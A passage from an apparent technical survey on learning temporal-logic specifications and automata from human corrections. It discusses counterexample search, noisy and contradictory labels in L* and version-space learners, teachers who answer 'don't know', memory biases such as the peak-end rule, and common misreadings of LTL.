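The learning algorithm, CAPAL, stores the person's label and uses it instead of the language model's answer for that trace. It then uses Rivest–Schapire analysis to look for the earliest step at which its automaton goes wrong. This means replacing the beginning of the counterexample with another history that the automaton puts in the same state, and checking whether the label changes.

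In the stricter key task, touching the goal before having the key ruins the run. The three-state automaton wrongly accepts gkg because it treats the single step g like the empty trace. These two histories need different states, since following the empty trace with kg gives an acceptable run, while following g with kg does not. The search has traced the mistake to the first step, although the person may have objected only at the end. If CAPAL finds no such step, it corrects the label of the state that the trace reaches. It rebuilds the automaton from its updated table and never patches a single transition.

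Of the methods in this section, this one locates an error most precisely, but it needs labels for runs that nobody has performed, such as kg. In CEDAR the language model supplies those labels, so the search can end at the wrong step if the model misinterprets the instruction.

One author supplied all 17 counterexamples for the three constraints. The last column gives the maximum number of counterexamples L* could need for an automaton of that size if every membership answer were correct.

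| Constraint | Human counterexamples | States in the final DFA | Maximum for L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 | 1 |

(A different count in the paper appears to give the mining constraint three states.) The forest rule has only two states but took four counterexamples, so some of them probably corrected the language model's answers rather than revealing new states. For a simple rule, the person may spend much of their effort correcting the model.

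With the learned constraints, CEDAR's agent found a diamond and obeyed the sleeping rule in all five trials of the diamond task. None of four versions of two program-writing agents did both in any of their five trials. With so few trials, CEDAR's true success rate could be as low as 48%. The experiment also doesn't show how well the method would work for an ordinary user, who hasn't designed the alphabet and may not notice the traces that matter.

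### Repairing a program from button presses

Chung and Cakmak (2020), in *Iterative Repair of Social Robot Programs from Implicit User Feedback via Bayesian Inference*, start with an automaton that has the correct states but not the exact conditions for moving between them. A storytelling robot, for instance, has states for reading, waiting and stopping. It should wait when the listener looks away, which depends on how far the face turns and for how long. The programmer leaves these thresholds blank and gives each a probability distribution.

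The user fills in the blanks by pressing buttons. "Go back" means the robot shouldn't have changed state, so the system relabels every moment since the last transition with the previous state. "Next" means the robot should already have moved to the next state, so the system relabels a fixed stretch of time before the press with that state. It then updates its distribution over values for the blanks, favouring those that would have made the program follow the corrected sequence of states most closely.

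Each button has an explicit rule for locating the error. The rule for "Go back" is exact if the user is objecting to the latest transition, since the robot knows when that happened. The rule for "Next" depends on a guess about how long people wait before pressing. Chung and Cakmak suggest replacing the fixed window with a method that infers which moments prompted the correction. In simulation, shifting the corrections by up to two seconds lowered the final match with the intended states, but the match still averaged at least 91%.

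Ten people then used a real robot in two activities, four times each. In a neck-exercise session, the average number of corrections fell from 6 to 0.25. In a question-and-answer session, it fell only from 5 to 2.88. One participant complained that the robot had become very quick to skip questions while they were still talking. Some of the failures occurred because the system treated a lack of correction as approval, and so needed people to correct every error. According to the logs, some users hadn't pressed "Go back" when the robot skipped ahead, so the system learned to do it again.

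Chung and Cakmak's method can't learn an order rule that the programmer left out, because it never adds a state. It would be useful in combination with learners that do. CEDAR assumes that the system can detect events such as "it is night", and Chung and Cakmak show how a person's corrections can tune such a detector.

### Teaching in lessons

Feedback can also come after every single action. Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, have a trainer call each move good or bad, and make long LTL formulas learnable by splitting them into lessons. (Their first author is Guan Wang. Anjiabei Wang led the studies of corrections.)

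For example, patrolling between a table and a fridge is written G F(table ∧ F fridge). The trainer first teaches "go to the table" and "go to the fridge", then "go to the table and after that the fridge", and finally the patrol. The candidate formulas for each lesson come from applying a list of templates to what the robot has already learned, so the robot never has to search all formulas of the final size.

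Within a lesson, the robot chooses an action that about half of the remaining candidates would recommend. Each candidate that conflicts with the trainer's verdict gets a strike, and the robot then considers only those with the fewest strikes. A wrong verdict therefore doesn't permanently eliminate the target, because later feedback can bring it back.

Wang, Trimbach and colleagues prove that a simple version of this procedure finds the target if the error rate stays below 1/(2m), where m is the number of steps needed to tell the candidates apart. For five steps, the limit is 10%. Twenty people recruited online each trained three of five missions on a small grid. Although 32.7% of the feedback was wrong, on each mission more than 60% of the people who trained it reached a similarity of at least 0.9 to the target. This is better than one would expect from the theorem, perhaps because the actual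 algorithm uses each verdict to test many candidates at once.

However, that score measures whether the learned formula produces the right moves, and most moves on the grid don't depend on history. A robot could therefore miss the part of the rule that concerns the past and still count as a success. For example, "reach the charger" and "reach the charger without touching the table first" have a similarity of 0.98.

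The participants were reasonably good at designing lessons, and about 63% of their lesson plans were enough to build the mission from the templates. In an earlier study reported in Guan Wang's thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (2020), people picked lessons from a list and heard after each choice whether the robot could now learn the mission. They needed 7.6 choices on average, whereas picking at random would have taken 21.3.

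One basic task that went badly was G fridge, which requires the robot to start at the fridge and stay there. If the robot starts anywhere else, it breaks the formula at the first step, and no later action can repair that. Some trainers still praised it for moving towards the fridge, another case of people giving feedback on a run that had already failed. They were judging whether the robot's situation was improving, but the learner treated their feedback as describing what the formula required.

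In an experiment in the thesis, people watched a simulated dog over several episodes and tended to give positive feedback when its behaviour was improving and negative feedback otherwise. "Good" can thus mean "better than last time", which supports a weak reading of praise as well as of corrections.

### What the moment of intervention reveals

When people step in late, the length of the delay is also informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm putting shaped blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and people could grab and guide it at any time.

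A model using seven features of the motion, such as its directness and its closeness to the path people would expect, predicted the first correction in each trial better than a model using only the path's efficiency. The timing of a person's push also helped to infer, from the first moment of the push, which hole they meant. Timing stopped helping when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. It also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go very near the right hole.

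Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that the decision to intervene depends on the history of the motion as well as its current state. Their comparison doesn't establish this, since both models received the whole history and differed only in their features. *Q-OIL* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It found that the robot's latest action was about equally good, relative to the best available one, whether or not people intervened. Recent progress did differ, and people took over after the estimated value of the situation had stalled or fallen. This conflicts with the common assumption, made for instance in the theoretical part of *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), that the probability of an intervention depends only on the current state and action.

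Wang and Fitzgerald turn the timing into training data. They use 876 corrections from the same block-placing study, all made in the first 90% of the movement, and construct pairs in which one piece of behaviour should have a higher value than another:

- After the intervention, the corrected motion should be worth more than the planned one. The comparison is either between the two whole trajectories or between 30 matching points along them.
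- Before the intervention, one hypothesis is that the value falls steadily, so each state is worth more than the next. The alternative, which draws on the peak-end rule from psychology, is that the value rises to a peak and then drops. Since nobody observes the peak, the learner estimates its position along with the values.

A neural network learns a value function from each set of pairs. The researchers then test how well it identifies the intended hole and predicts the time left until a correction. The first column measures the divergence from the correct distribution over goals, and lower numbers are better in both columns.

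| Pairs used for training | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected trajectory over planned one | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected over planned, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Value falls steadily before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Value peaks, then drops | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The replacement is therefore more useful for learning what the person wanted, and the behavior leading up to it for predicting when they will step in. Using both kinds of pairs did about as well on each task as using whichever kind was better for that task, and it also worked for people whose data the learner had never seen.

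The steady-fall model predicted interventions with about 0.17 seconds less error than the peak-and-drop model. This result favours one way of labelling the data, but doesn't show that people's opinion of a robot always declines steadily. The advantage also depends on comparing neighbouring moments. When the learner compared all pairs of moments, still assuming a steady fall, the error rose to 1.14 seconds, slightly worse than the peak-and-drop model's. The peak-and-drop model also has more to estimate, which may have made its predictions worse.

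As a check, Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the values before making predictions. The error increased for five of their six models, so the order carries information. But shuffling also hides which value is the latest, so the error could increase even if a person reacted only to the latest value.

### Using timing to learn an automaton

In these timing studies, the learner learns value functions over features of a movement. It doesn't learn automata, and the block-placing task has no order rule for an automaton to represent. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used their learned values to control a robot.

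To join the two lines of work, a learner would first need to convert the motion into a trace of propositions. It would then need a model of how long people take to react to a violation. Each candidate automaton implies a step at which the run first went wrong, so the learner could calculate how likely the delay between that step and the person's reaction would be if that candidate were the target.

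In the fork incident, the violation occurs at the fork under φ2, but two steps earlier, at the bowl, under the order rule "plate before bowl, fork allowed". Suppose a teacher who has seen a violation steps in with probability q at each step. The probability of an immediate reaction to the fork is then q, while the probability of reacting to the bowl two steps late is (1 − q)²q. The timing therefore favours φ2 by 4 to 1 for an attentive teacher with q = 0.5, but by only about 1.6 to 1 for a distracted one with q = 0.2. The order rule loses some probability but remains a candidate, whereas the strong reading would eliminate it.

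Existing studies don't allow q to be estimated with much confidence. A gripper drifting off course gets gradually worse, which fits a steadily falling value. But if the robot puts down the bowl before the plate, the run fails at that step, and the robot's later movements may look normal. To measure how people react to this kind of error, researchers could tell them the order rule, have the robot break it at a known step, and count the steps before anyone intervenes.

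## How mistaken and contradictory answers change the inferred automaton

Teachers can give wrong answers because they misread a trace or press the wrong button. This differs from intervening two steps late, when the teacher has still judged the run correctly. Neither L* nor Roy and Huang's learner allows for wrong answers. Shah and colleagues also assume that verdicts are always correct, but the ε in their belief update lets the learner recover from a wrong one.

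### One wrong label in L*

Suppose the target is "eventually g", and each step of a trace is either g or o (anything else). A trace is acceptable if it contains g, so the automaton needs only two states. L* queries the empty trace, g, o, gg and go, and proposes the right automaton after receiving these five labels.

Now suppose the learner checks its proposal with random tests, and one of them is og. The teacher should accept this trace but rejects it by mistake, which gives L* a counterexample to a correct automaton. The empty trace and o ought to share a state, but now they look different, because adding g gives a "yes" after one and a "no" after the other. L* extends its table as it did in the key task. If every other answer is right, the upper part ends up like this, with the wrong label appearing twice, in bold:

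| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by g | Followed by o |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| o | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| og | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner has now used 19 labels and proposes an automaton with four states. The row for oo matches the row for the empty trace, so the automaton returns to its start state after every second o. It therefore rejects ooog and ooooog as well as og, although nobody has mislabelled the longer traces.

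A correct label for ooog repairs this part of the damage. L* then ends with a five-state automaton that accepts every trace containing g except og. This automaton agrees with everything the teacher has said, and L* won't query og again because the table already holds an answer.

### How errors grow in larger automata

In "Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise", Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on random automata, most with 20 to 60 states. They flipped each trace's label with a small probability and kept the flips permanent, so repeating a query could not correct an error. Their learner was an optimised variant of L* that used random tests in place of equivalence queries and stopped after at most 250 rounds.

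| Labels flipped | Random traces that the learned automaton gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

The learned automaton was more accurate than the answers it came from only when fewer than about 0.25% of those answers were wrong. When 1% were wrong, it was more than twelve times less accurate than the answers.

The random tests probably explain much of this. By Ye and colleagues' formula, the first round alone uses about 1,200 tests. If 1% of the answers are wrong, even a perfect automaton will almost certainly fail at least one test, and every false counterexample leads to more states. Their learner usually ran until it reached the limit on rounds, and it returned automata about twice as large as the originals.

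The test traces averaged 99 steps, far longer than a person would want to judge. With traces averaging nine steps, a 1% error rate did less damage, but the learned automaton was still less accurate than the labels.

### One wrong label in a version space

One wrong label removes the target from Roy and Huang's version space. Suppose the target is φ1 and the teacher mistakenly accepts the bowl-first run. Of the 20 dinner-table rules, 13 remain, and φ1 is not among them. If all the later answers are right, the learner ends with "plate and bowl, in any order, and no fork", which is φ1 without the order requirement.

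The learner cannot detect the mistake from the dialogue. Every answer is consistent with one of the two formulas being compared, so the learner's questions can never empty the version space, and it stops normally, as it would if every answer had been correct. Only the starting sample can contain labels that no single formula within the size limit fits.

Suppose each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. Over 16 questions, which is about Roy and Huang's average on free traces, the target remains a candidate with probability 0.95^16, or about 0.44. L* is more likely to receive a wrong answer because it asks more questions. The chance that its 135-trace table for φ1 contains no mistake is about 0.001.

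The final check on random traces also becomes unreliable at this error rate. A teacher who errs 5% of the time answers all 60 tests correctly only about once in 22 attempts, so even a correct formula would nearly always fail the check.

### How much one label counts in a belief

In the Bayesian learner, ε determines how far a single wrong label shifts the belief. In another example with the original probabilities of 0.3 for φ1 and 0.7 for φ2, the target is φ1. The teacher wrongly accepts the bowl-first run, then correctly rejects it when asked about it two more times.

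| Answers so far | Probability of φ1, ε = 0.01 | Probability of φ1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Yes | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Yes, no | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Yes, no, no | 0.93 | 0.58 |

With the smaller ε, the wrong answer does more harm, but the learner also recovers faster once right answers outnumber wrong ones. If the learner never asks about that run again, it recovers slowly. Each plate-then-bowl demonstration doubles the odds of φ1, so bringing its probability back to 0.3 would take nine demonstrations with ε at 0.01 and six with ε at 0.1.

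The third row is the same in both columns because by then each formula has contradicted one label, so ε cancels out. The two opposite answers do not return the belief to 0.3, because the "yes" multiplies the weight of φ2 by 4, while the "no" multiplies the weight of φ1 by only 8/7. Contradictory answers about this run therefore favour φ2, whichever answer was the mistake.

For the same reason, no single ε matches a known error rate. If 5% of answers are wrong, a label should change the odds between the two formulas by a factor of 19. Getting that factor requires an ε of about 0.21 when the teacher accepts the bowl-first run and about 0.06 when the teacher rejects it.

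### Slips, contradictions and changes of mind

The teacher may give a wrong label, contradict an earlier answer, or start to want something different partway through.

| What happened | Answers about the bowl-first run | What the learner can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A slip, with no repeat question | no | Nothing, since some automaton fits any set of labels on different traces |
| A contradiction | no, yes | One answer doesn't fit the target, but not which |
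| A change of mind | no, no, yes, yes, yes | The later answers follow a different rule, if there are enough of them |

The learner has to keep asking about the same trace to tell a change of mind from a slip. If slips are independent and occur 5% of the time, the probability of three in a row is 1 in 8,000, so three new answers that agree with each other point strongly to a change.

A learner that filters candidates will rarely collect this evidence. Suppose the teacher begins with φ1 in mind and rejects the bowl-first run. The seven remaining rules all reject every bowl-first run, so the learner has no reason to ask about another one. If the teacher then stops caring about the order, the learner won't ask a question that could reveal the change.

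Two correct answers can also look like a contradiction. Suppose a camera photographs the table at fixed intervals and misses one object in one picture of each run. If it misses the plate in the middle of the good run and the bowl in the middle of the bad run, it records both runs as ∅, ∅, {Bowl, Plate}. The teacher, who watched both runs, accepts one and rejects the other, so the learner receives the same trace with two different labels.

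*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with faulty records of this kind. Its learner replaces each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k truth values, and looks for a formula that fits at least one trace in each group. With k = 1, each dinner-table record becomes a group of ten traces. The true runs are among them, so φ1 fits both labels.

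But this tolerance weakens the evidence. The group around the rejected run also contains a trace with a fork on the table, and φ2 rejects that trace, so the teacher's rejection no longer rules out φ2. In experiments with uncertain records, Fahim and colleagues still recovered formulas closer to the true ones than a standard learner did.

### Asking the same question again

The simplest remedy for slips is to ask about each trace three times and take the majority. With 5% independent errors, at least two of the three answers are wrong with probability

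3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

In the illustration above, taking the majority of three answers for each trace raises the target's chance of surviving 16 traces from 0.44 to about 0.89, but requires 48 answers. The third answer matters only when the first two disagree, so a learner that requests it only then gets the same protection with about 34 answers on average.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. People remember their earlier answers, and a person who finds a trace confusing may misread it the same way each time. If half of the errors recur at every repetition, the survival probability after majority voting is only about 0.65. Repetition does not correct errors that arise because the teacher misunderstands the task. Ye and colleagues found that their learner tended to reproduce errors that followed a pattern.

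Little is known about how often people mislabel traces. Shah and colleagues don't report how many of the 81 verdicts in their user study were wrong. The closest figure is from Guan Wang and colleagues' lessons on a small grid, where 32.7% of the trainers' feedback was wrong. At that rate, a strict filter would keep the target through 16 answers about 0.2% of the time, and through 16 majority votes about 1% of the time. But the trainers judged single moves, so their error rate may be a poor guide to verdicts on finished runs.

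### Taking an answer back

L* reuses stored answers instead of asking the same question again, which saves questions but also hides contradictions. When a contradiction does appear, for instance during a random test, L* can't just replace the old label with the new one, because it has already built states based on the old label.

Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, solve this by storing the answers outside the learner. A component called the Reviser keeps them in a tree. It answers the learner's queries from the tree, and consults the real system only when the tree has no answer or when a proposed automaton needs testing. If a new observation conflicts with a stored one, the Reviser does the following:

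1. It decides which observation to keep, either the most recent or the most frequent.
2. It removes only the stored information that conflicts with that choice.
3. It restarts the learner, which asks its questions from the beginning and gets most of the answers from the tree.

Suppose this happens in the "eventually g" task, and a later test of og gets a "yes". Under the most-recent rule, the Reviser replaces the wrong label. L* then restarts, finds the labels for the empty trace, g, o, gg and go in the tree, and proposes the two-state automaton without asking any new questions.

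The most-recent rule suits a teacher who has changed their mind. If the teacher makes random mistakes, however, it can just as easily replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the most-frequent rule is better. The most-frequent rule needs at least three answers to help, because it breaks ties in favour of the newest.

Ferreira and colleagues tested the framework on 36 models of real systems, each with 4 to 66 states. They compared it with the usual practice of repeating every query and passing the majority answer to the learner. Both approaches used 5 to 30 repetitions.

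| | Majority voting alone | With the Reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with the right model | 79.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of tests spent checking proposed automata | 89.1% | 59.8% |

The Reviser gave the better configuration in 70% of the experiments, with either a higher success rate or the same rate with fewer tests. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the Reviser needing fewer repetitions, because a run could still succeed when a few wrong answers reached the learner. They used the most-recent rule for stored answers and then returned the automaton that the learner had proposed most often.

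It is unclear how much noise the method withstood, because the paper gives the highest noise level as a probability of 0.1 per symbol in one place and as 0.1% in another. A ten-step trace would stay undistorted 35% of the time at the first level and 99% of the time at the second. Ferreira and colleagues have not yet tested a target that actually changes, although the most-recent rule is meant for that case.

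Each run on these systems could use up to 10 million queries, far more than a person could answer. The systems also produce an output at every step, so two observations that begin with the same inputs can conflict even if their later inputs differ. A person judges a whole trace, so two verdicts conflict only if the traces are identical. A learner that questions people would have to repeat some traces on purpose to find any conflicts.

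A version-space learner would also benefit from keeping answers separate from the conclusions it draws from them. It loses the target permanently only because it never reconsiders the formulas it deleted. If it keeps the labels and can regenerate the formulas, it can withdraw a suspect label and filter the formulas again. This takes computing time, but the teacher doesn't have to repeat any answers because the other labels remain valid.

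### Letting a formula break a few labels

Some learners do not have to decide which answer was wrong. Fahim and colleagues describe an established version of formula learning that looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies at most a chosen fraction of the traces. The correct formula contradicts one of the 19 labels in the "eventually g" table, or 5.3%. A learner with an allowance of 6% would return that formula and treat the label on og as an error.

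An efficient questioner asks about each point only once, so a learner that tolerates errors can discard its only evidence on a point. Suppose φ1 is the target and the learner has 16 correct labels. Only one of the labelled runs is bowl-first, and the teacher's rejection of it is the only evidence that order matters. If the learner is allowed one error, it can ignore that label, drop the order requirement and return a smaller formula.

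PICK eliminates a candidate only after two downvotes. In the illustration with 5% errors and 16 answers, a target that can withstand one contradiction survives with probability 0.81, without any repeated questions. Wrong candidates can also withstand one contradiction, so the learner needs at least two labels against each of them.

### Teachers who may say "don't know"

Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no question forces an unsure teacher to guess. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Moeller, Wiener and colleagues, 2023) adapts L* to a teacher with gaps in their knowledge and uses a solver to help fill in the missing entries.

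In the "eventually g" task, answering "don't know" about og leaves a blank instead of the wrong label. The blank doesn't separate the empty trace from o, so the two-state automaton still fits every answer.

Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) build a newer learner on this principle in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*. The learner stores the answers in a tree and gives two prefixes separate states only if some continuation has a definite "yes" after one and a definite "no" after the other. If n prefixes all differ from one another in this way, the automaton needs at least n states. A solver then looks for an automaton with n states that fits all the definite answers. If there is none, the learner allows one more state.

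Blanks make the computation much harder because they bring back the NP-hard search that L* avoids. Laumen and colleagues report that the implementation by Moeller and colleagues could handle only about half of a standard benchmark collection, while their own solved almost all of it, within 200 seconds per problem.

These learners also treat "don't know" as "don't care". They accept any automaton that fits the definite answers, and Laumen and colleagues look for the smallest. If a teacher answers "don't know" whenever the bowl goes down first, φ1 and φ2 both fit, and φ2 has one fewer state. The robot will then ignore the order, even if the teacher has a preference and only needed more time to think.

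A teacher who doesn't know whether a trace is acceptable may still know how the answer relates to that for another trace. In *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026) let the teacher add conditions of the form "if this trace is acceptable, so is that one". The learner passes these conditions to a solver along with the definite answers. The teachers in the paper are programs that verify software, but people can state such conditions too. For example, someone may be unsure whether the fork can be placed before the plate, but certain that if it can, it can also be placed afterwards.

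All three methods still rely on every definite answer being right, so their benefit with a human teacher depends on how many mistakes become "don't know" answers. If four out of five did, an error rate of 5% would fall to 1%, and the target would remain consistent with 16 definite answers with probability 0.85, close to the result of asking every question three times. The learner would need more questions to make up for the "don't know" answers. For φ1 and φ2, more questions might not help, because every trace that separates the two rules puts the bowl down first and so raises the same doubt.

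## How limited memory and misread wording distort what is learned

Repeating a question helps against random mistakes, but not against a mistake that a person makes every time. Someone who always forgets how a run began, or who understands a word differently from the learner, gives answers that describe a different task but never contradict one another. The learner therefore has no sign of the mistake and can become certain of the wrong automaton.

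### A teacher who recalls only the last two events

Suppose a robot places objects on a table, and each step of a trace is a single event, "plate", "bowl" or "other" (any other object). A run ends when the robot places the bowl, and the target requires it to place the plate at some point before that. The teacher can't see the table, listens to a spoken log, and recalls only the last two events.

The teacher accepts "plate, bowl". After "plate, other, bowl", they recall only "other, bowl" and reject the run because they don't remember a plate. A learner that trusts both labels infers that the bowl must immediately follow the plate.

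The correct automaton and the learned one have the same four states: no plate yet, plate down, accepted and rejected. They differ in one transition. An "other" event after the plate is down should leave the state unchanged, but in the learned automaton it leads back to "no plate yet".

That transition affects many runs. If n events come before the bowl and each is "plate" or "other", there are 2^n possible runs. The target accepts all but one, while the teacher accepts half. The teacher errs only by rejecting acceptable runs. It makes no mistakes when n = 1, but it wrongly rejects one of the four runs when n = 2 and seven of the 16 when n = 4.

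### Why forgetting can make the automaton larger

A rule that uses only the end of a run can require a larger automaton than one that uses all of it. The run could end at any step, so the automaton has to keep track of the last k events throughout. With |Σ| kinds of event, there are |Σ|^k possible sequences of k events, so the automaton may need up to that many states, plus some for runs too short to fill the teacher's memory.

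Suppose the only events are "plate" and "other", and the target rule is that the first object placed must be a plate. An automaton for this rule needs only three states: nothing placed yet, plate first, and something else first. A teacher who recalls only the last three events mistakes the earliest of these for the first. In any run of three or more events, their verdict therefore depends on whether the third event from the end was "plate". An automaton that reproduces these verdicts needs nine states, one for each of the 2³ possible three-event sequences and one for the start. It needs 33 states if the teacher recalls five events.

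The learned automaton therefore grows as the teacher's memory improves, until the teacher can remember the whole run and three states are enough again. The bound on the number of questions L* asks grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so it is more than a hundred times higher for 33 states than for three. Learners that search for formulas may be less affected, because a formula can count steps from the end with nested "next" operators, and its length grows only in proportion to k.

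(With more than two kinds of event, yes-or-no verdicts can't require all |Σ|^k states. If two sequences differ only in their oldest event, one more event makes them identical, so only the present verdict can separate them.)

### Short questions and their limits

A teacher who recalls k events judges every trace of at most k events correctly. This is another reason to prefer the shortest distinguishing trace, which Roy and Huang's breadth-first search already returns. If every labelled trace has at most k events, all the labels are correct and the guarantee for their learner still holds.

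Automata theory shows that two automata with m and n states that accept different traces must disagree on some trace of at most m + n − 2 steps. For φ1 and φ2, which have four and three states, this limit is five steps, but a single step with only the bowl is enough to separate them. The two versions of the key task also have three and four states, so the same limit applies, and the shortest trace that separates them, gkg, has three steps.

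Short questions can't help if the teacher can't remember even the shortest trace that distinguishes two possible specifications. For example, the shortest trace that separates "plate at some point before the bowl" from "plate immediately before the bowl" has three events, "plate, other, bowl", and the teacher in the illustration misjudges it.

Longer traces may also appear in a random starting sample and in the final random tests. Even if the learner has found the right rule, a forgetful teacher can wrongly refute it on a long test trace.

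### How people look back on an experience

Real forgetting is less regular than a window of k events. Psychologists have repeatedly found that when people rate an extended experience afterwards, the overall rating depends mainly on the most intense moment and the last one (the peak-end rule), while the length of the experience has little effect of its own (duration neglect).

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The order of the trials varied between students. Throughout each trial, they reported their discomfort on a dial from 0 to 14. Discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds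 in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds, which most students still found unpleasant.

The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points, 17 chose it, while the other 11 split almost evenly. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

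On average, the students judged the relative durations of the trials correctly, but those judgments correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16, compared with 0.80 for remembered discomfort). Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people neglected duration because they didn't attend to it when choosing. A learner therefore can't rule out this kind of distortion by checking that the teacher remembers the run.

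Watching a film clip is closer to watching a robot. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students pleasant and unpleasant clips, each in a short version and one about three times as long. Lengthening the pleasant clips raised their average rating only from 50 to 53 out of 100.

The pattern also appears when people judge someone else's experience from a written record. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people saw lists of discomfort ratings supposedly made every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The fourth rating raises the total from 15 to 19 but lowers the average of the peak and the end from 8 to 6. A robot trained on such judgments might learn to follow a large spill with a smaller one.

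The rule weakens after several weeks, according to a review of the evidence in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*. For ordinary days, the average feeling weighted by duration best predicted people's ratings, and they largely ignored how the day ended. For a demanding mental task, *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped predict later ratings, but the total did not.

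All these studies concern feelings. Such effects can distort a score or a comparison between two whole runs more than a judgment of whether the plate came before the bowl. Judgments made during a run may also differ from those made afterwards, since a peak-and-drop pattern was not the best predictor of when corrections were made in the study described earlier.

### A history-dependent goal or a biased rating

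Someone who rates an experience by its peak and end has to keep track of the worst moment so far and the current one. With five levels of discomfort, an automaton needs 15 states to track both, because the worst level can't be lower than the current one. The person may only want as little discomfort as possible, which a memoryless reward could express, but their ratings depend on history.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, model ratings of this kind. They assume that a person's score for a whole run is

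G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at time t, and h is a hidden state that δ updates after each step, so the reward R for a step can depend on anything h stores about the past. A recurrent neural network learns R, δ and the initial hidden state from total scores alone, by minimising the squared error of its predictions. An agent that trains on the learned reward also receives the hidden state, which makes the rewards Markovian again, as a reward machine does.

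Early and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In one, treasure has value only after the agent has visited a key, but the learner is given only the agent's position. A memoryless model predicted the scores with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the network that did best across the tasks. That network's hidden states separated according to whether the agent had visited the key, although the network was never given that distinction.

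Programs generated the scores. When Early and colleagues swapped labels at random, they usually had to swap at least 30% of them before that network did as badly as the memoryless model did with clean labels. But random swaps only add noise. If a rater has a systematic bias, the network can learn the bias as part of the hidden state, just as it learned whether the agent had the key.

Early and colleagues point out that the hidden state can represent something in the environment that only the person sees, or something in the person's mind, and that the two are mathematically equivalent. In one of their examples, a holiday planner that learns from star ratings might focus on a few memorable moments because those determine the ratings. They leave open whether an agent should follow such a bias or correct for it.

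The same problem arises in the bowl illustration. A teacher who wants the bowl immediately after the plate and one who wants the plate at any earlier point but recalls two events give the same label to every run. However many labels the learner collects in that way, it can't tell them apart. It needs data in which the teacher's memory changes and the goal stays the same:

| What the learner does | Teacher who wants the bowl immediately after the plate | Teacher who wants the plate earlier but recalls two events |
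|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full list of events in view | Still rejects "plate, other, bowl" | Accepts it |
| Stops after "plate, other" and asks whether the bowl can go down next | Says no | Says yes |
| Asks after the run whether the plate was down | Says yes | Says no, or isn't sure |
| Has the teacher lay the table | Always lays the bowl straight after the plate | May lay something in between |

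Asking during the run can reveal what people neglect as well as what they forget. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students who chose the long trial would have kept their hand in the water after 60 seconds if someone had offered them a towel. The memory check in the third row would miss this bias, because most of those students knew which trial was longer.

These tests assume that changing the presentation doesn't change the goal. They also can't determine which judgment should count. If a person sees the full record and still prefers the run with the better ending, the ending may be part of what they want.

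### How people misread temporal logic

Misunderstood language also causes consistent errors. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied misunderstandings of LTL in four rounds over two years. In the first round, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions and answered one another's, and the researchers used the most revealing questions in the later rounds. Those rounds involved 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

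Participants translated English into formulas and formulas into English, and decided whether a trace satisfied a given formula. Writing formulas was the hardest task. Both later groups of students got 47% of these answers wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, the two student groups got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Mistakes on traces were rarer. Those that Greenman and colleagues could classify made up about 12% and 14% of the students' answers and 3% of the researchers'.

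Four misconceptions matter most here:

- Some people think that "x until y" can hold even if y never happens. This was the most common mistake in judging traces.
- Others think that x must stop being true when y becomes true. Greenman and colleagues call this reading "ExclusiveU".
- Many people leave out an "always", as if a condition stated once applied at every step. This was the most common mistake in writing formulas.
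- Some expect "eventually" to refer to the first time something happens. Four of the researchers made this mistake when they wrote F(r ∧ X G ¬r) for a red light that is on exactly once.

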